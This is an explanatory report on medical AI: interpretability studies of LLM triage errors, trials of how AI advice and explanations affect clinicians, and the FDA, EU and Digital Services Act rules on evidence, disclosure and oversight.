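Other researchers study the numbers inside the model. Each layer of an LLM produces a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment the model processes, and most of these numbers mean nothing individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each list from a few patterns out of many thousands. Researchers call these patterns features and label each one by looking at the text that makes it active. They might label a feature "medical" if it is active in descriptions of symptoms but not in other text.

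A feature's label shows only a correlation. To find out whether the feature affects the answer, researchers have to switch it off or strengthen it and run the model again.

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) used these methods to investigate why the answer format changes a chatbot's triage advice. This effect is at issue in the dispute over ChatGPT Health's score. They gave 60 cases in patients' language to two versions of Google's Gemma 3 and to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, once with instructions to choose one of four letters and once without. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the model's internal numbers whether a case might be an emergency.

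| Model | Accuracy with free text compared with letters, in percentage points | Probe's AUC while the model reads the case | Probe's AUC just before it chooses a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +16.7 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −10.0 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.7 (not significant) | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The medical features were active while the models read the case but inactive in all 60 cases when the models chose a letter. Most of the features active at that point responded to the answer instructions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the format probably affects how a model turns what it has read into an answer, rather than how it reads the case.

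This is plausible, but the study did not trace the error to its cause. The models read from left to right, so their internal numbers for the case must be the same whether or not answer instructions follow it. The loss of information about emergencies also does not match the errors. Gemma 4B did much worse when answering with letters but kept most of this information, while Qwen lost nearly all of it and did no worse. The probes also found a similar loss just before free-text answers. Intervening on features associated with the format in Gemma 4B changed at most two of its 60 answers.

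A simpler experiment, which didn't require looking inside the model, explained more. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which recommendation, Gemma 4B's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to the 71.7% it had achieved with free text. Its difficulty was therefore connected with the original arrangement of letters and recommendations. Shuffling made little difference to the other two models.

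Basu and colleagues also found that a model's answers may not reflect information inside it. A probe of Qwen 2.5 7B separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982, but the model's answers identified only 45% of the dangerous ones. They call this a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action, but an AUC and a share of cases caught are different measures. The probe may also have used the source of each case as a shortcut. Of the 200 cases written by physicians, 132 were dangerous, compared with only 12 of the 200 real patient messages. Ranking every physician-written case above every real message would already give an AUC of 0.83.

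The team then tried to correct the model using the internal information. The best method recovered 19 of 79 missed dangers and lost 4 of 65 correct detections. Although 3,695 features were associated with danger, changing those most closely linked to it altered no decisions. The problem may lie in the features rather than the general approach. The researchers had trained their autoencoder on only these 400 cases, and an average of 1,455 features were active at once, compared with 100 in the Qwen autoencoder that Fraile Navarro's team used. Still, in Yamin's experiment, a single sentence about the consequences of missing an emergency had helped GPT-5-mini more than these corrections helped this model.

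These results can't simply be applied to the largest chatbots, which have far more parameters than the 4 to 12 billion in the models tested. The answer format had opposite effects even on the two Gemma models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could study only the answers of the GPT, Claude and Gemini models they tested, because outsiders don't have access to these models' parameters.

Companies can examine their own systems. Anthropic, for example, has extracted millions of features from a Claude model and studied its internal activity in a safety audit. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) warn that much research on mechanisms uses small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting a single word. They cite a benchmark where ordinary prompting and further training often controlled LLMs better than methods based on the models' internal workings. They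 want researchers to judge an explanation by whether it leads to an action that works, and to compare that action with simpler alternatives. For a model used in triage, the obvious alternative is to change its instructions.

### Do explanations help the people who use them?

An imperfect explanation could still be useful if it helped doctors notice bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. They deliberately biased some of the AI predictions. One model favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was at least 80. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions.

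Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. Ordinary AI predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. Biased AI predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The 2.3-point difference between the two biased conditions could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse with heat maps to 7.2 points better). Most of the drop in accuracy remained even though the heat maps for biased predictions highlighted irrelevant things, such as low bone density in older patients, which could have warned the clinicians.

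The experiment used written cases in an online survey, and clinicians might be more careful or more hurried with real patients. It also tested only heat maps. A newer experiment, *Care to Explain?* (2024), compared two kinds of explanation among 220 physicians who read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. One kind marked the important part of the image, and the other showed similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was right, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time with the marked images and 85.3% with the similar cases. When the advice was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none. Marking the image seems to have made physicians more likely to follow the advice, which helped only when the advice was right.

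Written advice from an LLM can mislead doctors too. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Their average diagnostic score was 73%, compared with 85% for the other group. The trial did not separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the reasons given for them.

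The review *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) cites earlier experimental evidence that explanations may even make wrong predictions harder to recognise. Cinà and colleagues think the answer is better training, and compare the problem to researchers' misuse of statistical tests, which has not led anyone to abandon statistics. Training may help, but the Pakistani trial is a reason not to rely on it. According to Innani and colleagues, a panel of 37 experts convened by the cancer society ESMO considered performance and generalizability essential for AI tests used in cancer care, but explainability only recommended.

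### Treating an explanation as a hypothesis

Explanations have been more useful to researchers who had time to test them. Cinà and colleagues suggest that developers could use them to reject implausible models before starting an expensive trial. To do this safely, developers need to check that an explanation accurately describes how the model works. Innani and colleagues distinguish this from whether the explanation makes sense to a doctor. A heat map may highlight a tumour, as a pathologist would expect, even though covering the tumour doesn't change the model's prediction. Another may correctly show that a model relies on the edge of the slide, which makes no medical sense but is much more useful to a developer than the first map.

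Schirris and colleagues propose treating every explanation as a hypothesis that others can try to falsify. They define an explanation as a description in ordinary language that predicts what the model will do with new images. A heat map alone doesn't qualify, because it is a measurement that still needs interpreting.

Researchers tested an explanation of a model that estimates the risk from colorectal cancer using images of tissue. Earlier analyses suggested that the model gave higher scores to aggressive tumours and to tumour cells invading fat, and lower scores to well-organised tissue and areas containing immune cells. The researchers moved a small window across the tissue so that it gradually took in one of these features. The score rose as fat mixed with tumour cells came into view, as predicted, but it also rose when healthy glands or immune cells appeared, which contradicted the explanation.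 Moving the window also changes other things in the picture, and the researchers chose the places themselves, so these examples can't show how often the explanation fails. Elsewhere, glands also often received high scores, while the results for immune cells were inconsistent.

To compare explanations on more images, the team gave GPT-4o a description of each of 132 pieces of tissue, along with one explanation, and asked it to predict the model's score. A nonsense explanation about cows and camels gave an AUC of 0.55, close to guessing. The detailed medical explanation reached 0.62, and so did a crude one that said only that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it. On this test, the extra medical detail made the explanation more impressive but didn't improve GPT-4o's predictions, though GPT-4o's limited skill with tissue images may have hidden a real difference.

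## What evidence and disclosure are required of medical AI?

A company can sell a medical neural network in the United States or the European Union without knowing how it works. Regulators mostly ask for evidence of how well a product performs, and how much they ask for depends on its intended use. Some of their requirements are law, others are guidance on how a regulator plans to apply the law, and some of the most widely discussed ideas are only proposals.

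| Rule | Status and date | What it mainly asks for |
|---|---|---|
| US clearance of devices by comparison | Law since 1976 | Performance similar to an earlier device's |
| US plans for changing a cleared device | Law since December 2022, guidance since December 2024 | Tests that each new version must pass |
| US exemption for software that advises clinicians | Law since December 2016, guidance updated January 2026 | Reasons that a clinician can check |
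| US ideas for generative AI devices | Discussion paper, August 2026 | Performance in tests and in use |
| US disclosure rule for health-record software | Rule of 2024, binding from January 2025, removal proposed December 2025 | Facts about how developers built and tested a model |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Law, in application since May 2021 | Clinical evidence and postmarket monitoring |
| EU AI Act's duties for high-risk medical devices | Law, in application from August 2028 | Risk control, documentation and human oversight |
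| Reporting guidelines for research | Voluntary unless a journal requires them | A complete account of a study |

### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software intended to diagnose or treat disease. It has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. The FDA authorized most of them through a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

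A company whose software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram can usually do this by running the software on stored images with known diagnoses. It doesn't normally need a trial like the Swedish one. Devices with no suitable predicate take another route, and the highest-risk devices need full approval, which often requires clinical trials.

Performance can decline over successive clearances when each new device is compared only with its predicate. If each study establishes only that a device's sensitivity is no more than 2 percentage points below its predicate's, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% over five clearances without any device failing its comparison. The FDA can prevent this by also setting a fixed minimum sensitivity.

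The FDA publishes a summary of each clearance, but a hospital may learn little from it. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covered 692 AI devices. The public documents gave detailed results of performance studies for only 46.1% of the devices, and for 81.6% they omitted the ages of the people studied. Companies may have given the FDA more information, but a hospital can't use unpublished results to judge whether the test patients resembled its own.

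### Approval for future changes

A company that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to apply to the FDA again. With a predetermined change control plan, it can get permission for specified changes in advance. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan lists the intended changes, describes how the company will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA accepted the first of these plans in 2020, years before Congress wrote them into law, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

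For example, the maker of a mammography system might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The plan would name the test images and the minimum sensitivity and specificity. If the new version met those minimums, the company could release it without another application. The company could not use the plan to sell the system for a different disease.

A change plan is a practical answer to trials that study outdated versions, but it guarantees only what the planned tests measure. The Norwegian update could have passed a plan that checked only the total number of interval cancers with the highest score, even though the update changed which women received that score. A change plan also doesn't show whether radiologists respond to the new version as they did to the old one, unless the company includes a study of radiologists.

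### Software that a clinician can check

Some software for doctors needs no clearance because in 2016 Congress excluded software that meets four conditions from the definition of a device. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or guidelines, and it must advise health professionals, not patients. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

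The FDA's January 2026 guidance applies this exemption more generously than the previous version did. Software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation usually counted as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is medically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA still considers whether the software supports or directs a professional's judgement, and whether the professional can review the basis for its recommendation.

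The last condition comes closer than anything else in American device law to requiring understanding, but the doctor only has to understand the medical case for the advice. If an LLM recommends a lower dose of a drug because a patient's kidneys are weak, it can cite a blood test and a guideline, and the doctor can check both. Its written reasons may not describe how it arrived at the dose, but the doctor can still tell whether the dose is right. A network that gives only a 14% risk of sepsis gives the doctor no such evidence to check.

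The exemption also depends on the assumption that doctors will check advice when they can, but companies don't have to test whether they do. In the Pakistani trial, even doctors trained in using AI scored lower when an LLM's recommendations contained deliberate errors.

### Which chatbots fall outside the device rules?

The exemption for clinicians' software does not cover chatbots that advise patients, but most of these still escape regulation because American law defines a device by its intended use, and the makers of general chatbots say they do not intend them for diagnosis or treatment. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude currently fall outside the FDA's purview. OpenAI did not need to show the FDA any evidence before launching ChatGPT Health, which it describes as supporting medical care rather than providing diagnoses.

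Some products sold by device makers are also outside the rules. In 2024, the diabetes company Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users personal wellness advice. Dexcom said the feature did not require an FDA submission. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", because companies are choosing administrative uses until the FDA clarifies what evidence it wants.

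A company can therefore face stricter requirements for a narrow medical product than for a general chatbot that answers the same question. This is defensible if people use the chatbot mainly for other things, but less so when millions of people ask it about their symptoms, since their risk depends on the advice and not on the company's stated intention. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises companies to reconsider whether their patient-facing tools are exempt, even if they present them as educational.

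### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency states that it is not proposing a change of policy, and it leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance took years to follow.

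The FDA has usually expected companies to test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's worry that the range of inputs and outputs for generative AI "may be too large for such testing to be practical". A patient can describe chest pain in many ways, and the software can give different answers to the same description.

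Under the paper's framework, the FDA would judge risk on two axes. The first is how independently the product acts: it may give information, give information that directs an action, act under a professional's supervision, or act alone. The second is how serious the consequences of relying on an error would be. For example, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with the same amount of supervision.

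A hypothetical chatbot that tells people with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department would provide only information, but because this information directs an action, the chatbot would belong in the second of the four positions. Its errors could be fatal, which would put it near the top of the consequences axis. A hypothetical product that renews prescriptions for hay fever tablets without involving a doctor would be in the most independent position because it acts alone, but its errors would usually have limited consequences. The FDA has not said which of the two would need more evidence. Covington points out that the agency has not assigned levels of scrutiny to the different regions of the grid or explained how they relate to the three existing classes of device.

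The chest pain chatbot may also be less well supervised than its position suggests. The harm from a product depends on how often it makes errors, how often nobody corrects them, and how serious the results are. Someone who asks about chest pain may be the only person who sees the answer, and may not know enough to notice a mistake. The FDA is considering whether to treat products for patients as riskier for this reason. It would not give a company credit for adding "talk to your doctor" to advice that tells the user to do something. It would also examine whole conversations, because a chatbot can start with general information and gradually start telling the user what to do.

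### Testing a product like a doctor

The FDA is considering a competency-based assessment, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. It would test the finished product, not just the foundation model inside it. In the first stage, benchmarking, the company would test the product without patients. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, lists ten possible elements, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, asking follow-up questions, calculating doses and performing equally well for different groups of patients. A company would choose the elements relevant to its product.

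Several of these tests address faults that researchers have already found in chatbots. Testers would rephrase questions, change the order of the information and repeat the same case, which should reveal answers that depend on wording or chance. They would also check whether the product is too reassuring or sends too many people to hospital, so it couldn't pass by recommending the emergency department to everyone.

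The FDA would expect independent experts to judge the answers, and would allow an LLM to do so if it met the same standard of independence. Independence alone doesn't make an LLM's judgments reliable, because two LLMs can judge the same answer differently, as they did in the ketoacidosis case. A company would need to compare its LLM judge with clinicians before relying on it, although the clinicians may also disagree with one another.

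The comparison with doctors is weakest at this stage. An examination works for doctors partly because they have also spent years treating patients under supervision. Bean's experiment showed that a chatbot's exam scores are a poor guide to how well people do with its help. The FDA recognises that benchmarking may miss how a product performs in use, so it proposes a second stage, clinical confirmation, with five possible methods:

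| Method | What happens | Can it show what users do with the advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The product answers questions from past patients | No |
| Shadow deployment | The product runs during real care, but nobody treating the patient sees its output | No |
| Standardized patients | Trained actors talk to the product | Only partly |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its output in real cases | Not by itself |
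| Prospective study | People use the product while researchers record what happens | Yes |

A prospective study would not be necessary for every product. Omitting one is reasonable for a product that drafts radiology reports for a specialist to correct. But for a chatbot that advises the public on how urgently to seek care, the cheaper alternatives could miss the largest loss in Bean's experiment, which occurred after the model had given its suggestions. Actors playing patients also know which symptoms to mention, while real patients may not.

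Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the two stages are essentially what device engineers already call verification and validation, and questions whether new names will help. Lenz also raises the more basic problem that a company must decide what counts as a correct output before it can set a passing score, and the FDA does not discuss how to do this for a product whose outputs vary.

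### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a generative AI product goes on sale if the company monitored it more thoroughly afterwards. Companies could repeat the original benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and look for signs of worsening performance.

Innolitics argues strongly for this exchange because a study before sale tests one version on one group of people, often months before launch, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. The exchange would also spare companies the cost of large studies before they have any income. Innolitics sells the kind of testing it recommends, but it is right that a study before sale tests only one version, and the trials of AI Consult and Transpara had the same limitation.

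Monitoring provides much less assurance about rare dangers. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains dangerous advice and clinicians review 300 conversations chosen at random. The chance that they see none of the dangerous ones is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. They would need to review about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If people have a million conversations with the product each month, about 1,000 will contain dangerous advice. Repeating the original benchmarks would not help if they lacked the relevant case. Reviewers could improve their chances by concentrating on conversations about chest pain or suicide, but they would have to know which topics were likely to produce dangerous advice.

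Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence, but that in practice the agency has been reluctant to accept such data. Carrying out the ideas for postmarket monitoring may also require new legal powers.

Many products will depend on another company's foundation model, which that company may change whenever it chooses. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes, and suggests contracts and technical controls. It also proposes a voluntary file in which the model's developer could confidentially describe the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, and the developer's commitment to announce updates. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compared this to a gel capsule maker telling the FDA its ingredients without revealing them to the drug company.

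Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that submitting a file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. A weakness is that the file is voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information. A file would help most when a device maker can choose between several models and prefers one whose developer has supplied it.

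In the meantime, companies have few precedents to follow. The government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any device enabled by generative AI. Innolitics cites an UpDoc product, cleared in December 2025, as an LLM-enabled device and describes it as a conversation wrapped around a fixed medical protocol. The disagreement may be about what counts as generative AI.

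### What doctors, hospitals, companies and patients want

The paper attracted more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for oversight in proportion to risk. Few people would oppose that, but there is more disagreement about who should be responsible when a product fails. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and other providers want developers to be accountable for safety and performance, since developers are best equipped to evaluate their products.

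Hospitals also worry about money and staff. In an earlier consultation, in December 2025, the American Hospital Association told the FDA that monitoring should not be too burdensome. According to 24x7, the association warned that small and rural hospitals may lack the people and equipment to manage complex AI. If the FDA required evidence after sale instead of before, without saying who must collect it, some of the work could fall on these hospitals. But developers can't do all of it, because hospitals have the records that show what happened to each patient.

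The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. The Chamber fears that small differences in how the FDA describes two products could lead to very different obligations, so companies would design products around the boundaries. It also prefers tests of particular tasks to claims about general "competency". This is sensible, because a chatbot that is good at taking a medical history may still be bad at recognising an emergency.

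The Chamber opposes treating a product as riskier just because patients use it. It argues that the FDA should look at the whole path from the output to a medical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews the advice. A tool that suggests questions for an appointment is safer than one that changes a patient's medicine. But physicians in experiments often followed wrong advice, so a company that relies on human review as a safeguard should have to show that reviewers catch errors.

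Patient advocates are more concerned about products that the FDA doesn't regulate. The policy director of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that there should be more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. The FDA's questions about benchmarks and monitoring would not apply to these products if they remain outside the definition of a device.

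Some lawyers also doubt that the FDA has authority over products capable of doing a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. US states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products. Commenters were similarly divided in an earlier round, according to Al-Faruque (2025), *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*. AdvaMed, the device industry's association, thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

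### What health-record software must disclose

Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. A separate federal rule, published in January 2024, has since January 2025 required developers of certified health-record software to disclose to hospitals 31 facts about each predictive model they supply, including models like Epic's. The US health department certifies the software, and hospitals need certified software to take part fully in some government payment programmes.

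These facts include what the model predicts, which inputs it uses, where its training data came from, which uses the developer warns against, how the developer checked it for fairness, and how well it performed. Disclosing them could have helped hospitals notice that Epic had chosen a poor target and poor inputs for its model.

The rule doesn't set a minimum level of performance. Developers can also state that some information, such as the results of external validation, is not available. A hospital would at least know that the evidence was missing, but the developer could still sell the model.

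The disclosure resembles a model card, a short document that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card names the model's version and developer, its intended uses, and its unsuitable uses. It describes the training and test data and reports performance separately for relevant groups, such as men and women or people with different skin types. It also lists ethical concerns and known limitations. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 includes an example model card for medical devices.

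A model card can show that a system for reading skin photographs performed worse on dark skin, even if the card doesn't explain why. That result is enough for a clinic to decide not to use the system for some patients. But a card can't reveal a shortcut that the developer never looked for, and its figures apply only to the version and patients tested.

In December 2025, the health department proposed removing the disclosure requirement for AI models as part of a wider effort to reduce the demands on software developers. The proposal would change developers' duties only if the department adopts it in a final rule. Without the requirement, a large hospital could still demand the same facts in its contract, but a small one would have less bargaining power and is less likely to have staff who can test a model.

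### The European Union

The Medical Device Regulation, one of two laws that apply to medical AI in the EU, has applied since May 2021. It requires most software that informs diagnosis or treatment to have a certificate from an independent body. The company must supply clinical evidence and keep collecting data after sale. Under EU guidance from 2020, the evidence must show that the software's output has an established link to the patient's condition, that the software calculates the output accurately, and that the result is clinically useful in the intended patients.

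Companies must show that their software's output is linked to a medical condition, which requires scientific knowledge of medicine rather than of the network. For example, a company whose software measures narrowing in an artery must show that this narrowing is relevant to heart disease. It doesn't have to explain how the network's parameters turn a scan into a measurement.

The AI Act, which became law in August 2024, adds duties for companies whose AI devices need such a certificate. They must manage risks, check that their data are suitable, keep technical records, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. They must also design the system so that users can interpret its output and the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits and stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much.

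These duties were to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 August 2028. It also postponed the duties for a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed changing medical device law so that most of the AI Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

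The Act requires more understanding than American law does, but its requirements are still modest. A radiologist could understand that a system misses small tumours in dense breast tissue without knowing why. People affected by certain decisions will also have a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision. That right covers the separate list of high-risk uses, not every AI medical device.

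The EU also requires some of the information that the FDA suggests including in its voluntary files. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to describe the models' abilities and limitations to companies that build on them. A medical device company can use this information in its own assessment, but the law does not require the model's developer to test the model on patients.

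### Reporting guidelines

Regulators, hospitals and other researchers can judge a study only if its authors report what they did. Researchers have written reporting guidelines for three stages of a medical AI system's development. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that build or test a prediction model. Under its 27 items, authors should describe the patients, the outcome the model predicts, missing data, how they built the model, and how well it performs, including any differences between groups. They should also say whether others can obtain the data, code and model.

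DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small studies in real care. Researchers using it report how clinicians used the system, how often they followed or rejected its advice, what errors and harms occurred, and whether people's use of the system changed with experience. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomized trials and adds 14 items to the standard guideline for medical trials. Authors must give the version of the AI system, explain how staff selected and entered the data, describe the skills users needed, and analyse the system's errors.

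None of the guidelines requires good results or knowledge of how a model works. A researcher could follow TRIPOD+AI perfectly while reporting that a model is useless. But the guidelines would have exposed several problems in medical AI earlier. Researchers who must state their outcome and the source of their images have to disclose that they used costs as the outcome, or that all their COVID-19 images came from a different collection than their other images.

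Compliance with reporting guidelines has been uneven. In 2022, Andaur Navarro and colleagues examined 152 studies of medical prediction models built with machine learning and found that the typical study reported only 38.7% of the items in the original 2015 TRIPOD guideline. That guideline was not written for machine learning, so some of its items fitted these studies badly. In 2024, Martindale and colleagues found better reporting in 65 randomized trials of AI. The typical trial met 90% of the CONSORT-AI items they assessed, though only 10 of the trial reports mentioned using the guideline, and only 3 of the 52 journals that published them endorsed or required it. The reports often omitted the version of the algorithm, which a hospital needs to know to tell whether the product on sale is the one in the trial.

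## What must platforms and chatbot providers show about their effects on public debate?

Makers of medical devices must give regulators some evidence before they sell a product, but platforms usually need none before they change which political posts people see. The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring it. Under its Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, platforms don't need permission for a new feed ranking algorithm, but the largest ones must look for harm their services may do to society and let outsiders check their work.

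### How the Digital Services Act works

The strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates each service, and the company then has four months to comply. The latest round of designations, in August 2026, brought the total to 28 services, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*.

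The company must then "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" from the design, functioning or use of its services, under Article 34 in the text published by the Council of the EU. "Systemic risks" is the law's term for society-wide harms. One group of risks is "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", together with effects on public security. The others are the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression, and harm to public health, children and people's well-being. Companies must consider how their ranking algorithms contribute to each risk. They must carry out the assessment at least once a year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

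A company must respond with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, which may include testing and changing an algorithm. Every year, an independent auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations and gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. It must publish the risk assessment, its measures and the audit, though it may remove confidential information. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

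Suppose a platform plans to give replies more weight in its ranking formula. If the change is likely to have a critical impact on elections, the company must assess it first. But the law doesn't specify whether the company has to run an experiment, what it should measure, or how large an effect would be too large. In the United States, by contrast, a company's plan for changing a medical device has to name the tests and the minimum results in advance.

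The DSA also gives researchers two ways to get data. Those independent of commercial interests can ask for data that is already public on the platform. Researchers at recognised research organisations can also ask a national regulator to vet them and then order the company to share internal data, if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU. The company can object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, and the regulator decides. Under detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025, vetted researchers may request data such as the results of a company's own experiments on new features.

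### What the published reports contain

Companies published their first risk assessments in late 2024. In a typical report, the company estimates how severe and likely each harm would be without safeguards, lists its safeguards, and then estimates the remaining risk. Outsiders usually can't check the estimate of remaining risk, which is the important one.

*Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes in the Risk Assessment and Mitigation Measures* (Reich and Calabrese, 2025) examined the first reports from Meta, Google, TikTok and X. Reich and Calabrese thought the companies had concentrated on disinformation and neglected other threats to democracy, as the title of their article *Beyond Disinformation* (2025) suggests. The law mentions disinformation only as an example in its preamble, not in Article 34 or in Article 35, which covers the response to risks.

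A company that describes the danger as outsiders misusing its service can report how many fake accounts it has removed. This number is a poor surrogate outcome, because it can rise when there are more fake accounts to remove, and it doesn't measure what voters came to believe. It is also irrelevant if the problem is the company's own ranking formula. The campaign group Liberties reviewed the next round of reports in *From First to Second Iteration*. Its criteria included whether companies recognised risks in the structure of their services and whether anyone could measure how well their safeguards worked.

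In *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, Chapman (2026) says companies should name the measurements they use for each risk instead of only listing policies. The 2023 experiment on X's feed, which outsiders ran without the company's help, shows that such measurements are possible. X could have run a much larger version and put the result in its risk assessment.

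The audits have a similar weakness. An auditor can confirm that a company assessed the risk to elections and carried out the measures it promised. But the law does not define healthy civic discourse, so the auditor has no standard for deciding whether the measures were enough. The company also chooses and pays its auditor. The second round of audits, which covered 23 services, did find problems with transparency and user protection, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

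Data access could give outsiders a better check, but X failed to give researchers proper access even to public data, and the Commission accepted X's plan to correct this only in July 2026. Vetted researchers have started investigations through a newer route. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the research group AlgorithmWatch was using this route to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. Even complete records of what users saw would not show how the posts affected their opinions, because the algorithm chooses posts that suit each user's existing interests. The results of companies' own experiments would be more useful, but only if the companies had measured opinions as well as clicks.

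### Fines and investigations

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, as Pingen (2026), in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, describes. Larger fines followed, along with preliminary findings, to which companies can reply before the Commission decides:

| Date | Company | Decision | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | X | €120 million fine | Misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate advertising archive and poor data access for researchers |
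| 28 May 2026 | Temu | €200 million fine | Inadequate assessment of the risk from illegal products |
| 10 July 2026 | Meta | Preliminary finding | Addictive design |
| 20 July 2026 | AliExpress | €550 million fine | Failure to assess and reduce the risk from illegal products |
| 3 December 2026 | Meta | Preliminary finding | Scam advertisements |

None of the three fines was for an effect on political opinion, but the Temu decision matters for risk assessments in general. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that risk assessments were "not box-ticking exercises" and that Temu's was not based on solid evidence. The Commission drew on a mystery shopping exercise in which a high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. Those tests gave it an objective standard to compare with Temu's report,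 and there is no equivalent test for a political feed.

A company can report a risk every year without doing much about it. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission says the risk from scam advertisements stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly reports on Facebook and Instagram. But enforcement can improve a product. A few days earlier, Meta had avoided a fine in another case by making it easier to report illegal posts, which had taken up to 20 clicks, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026).

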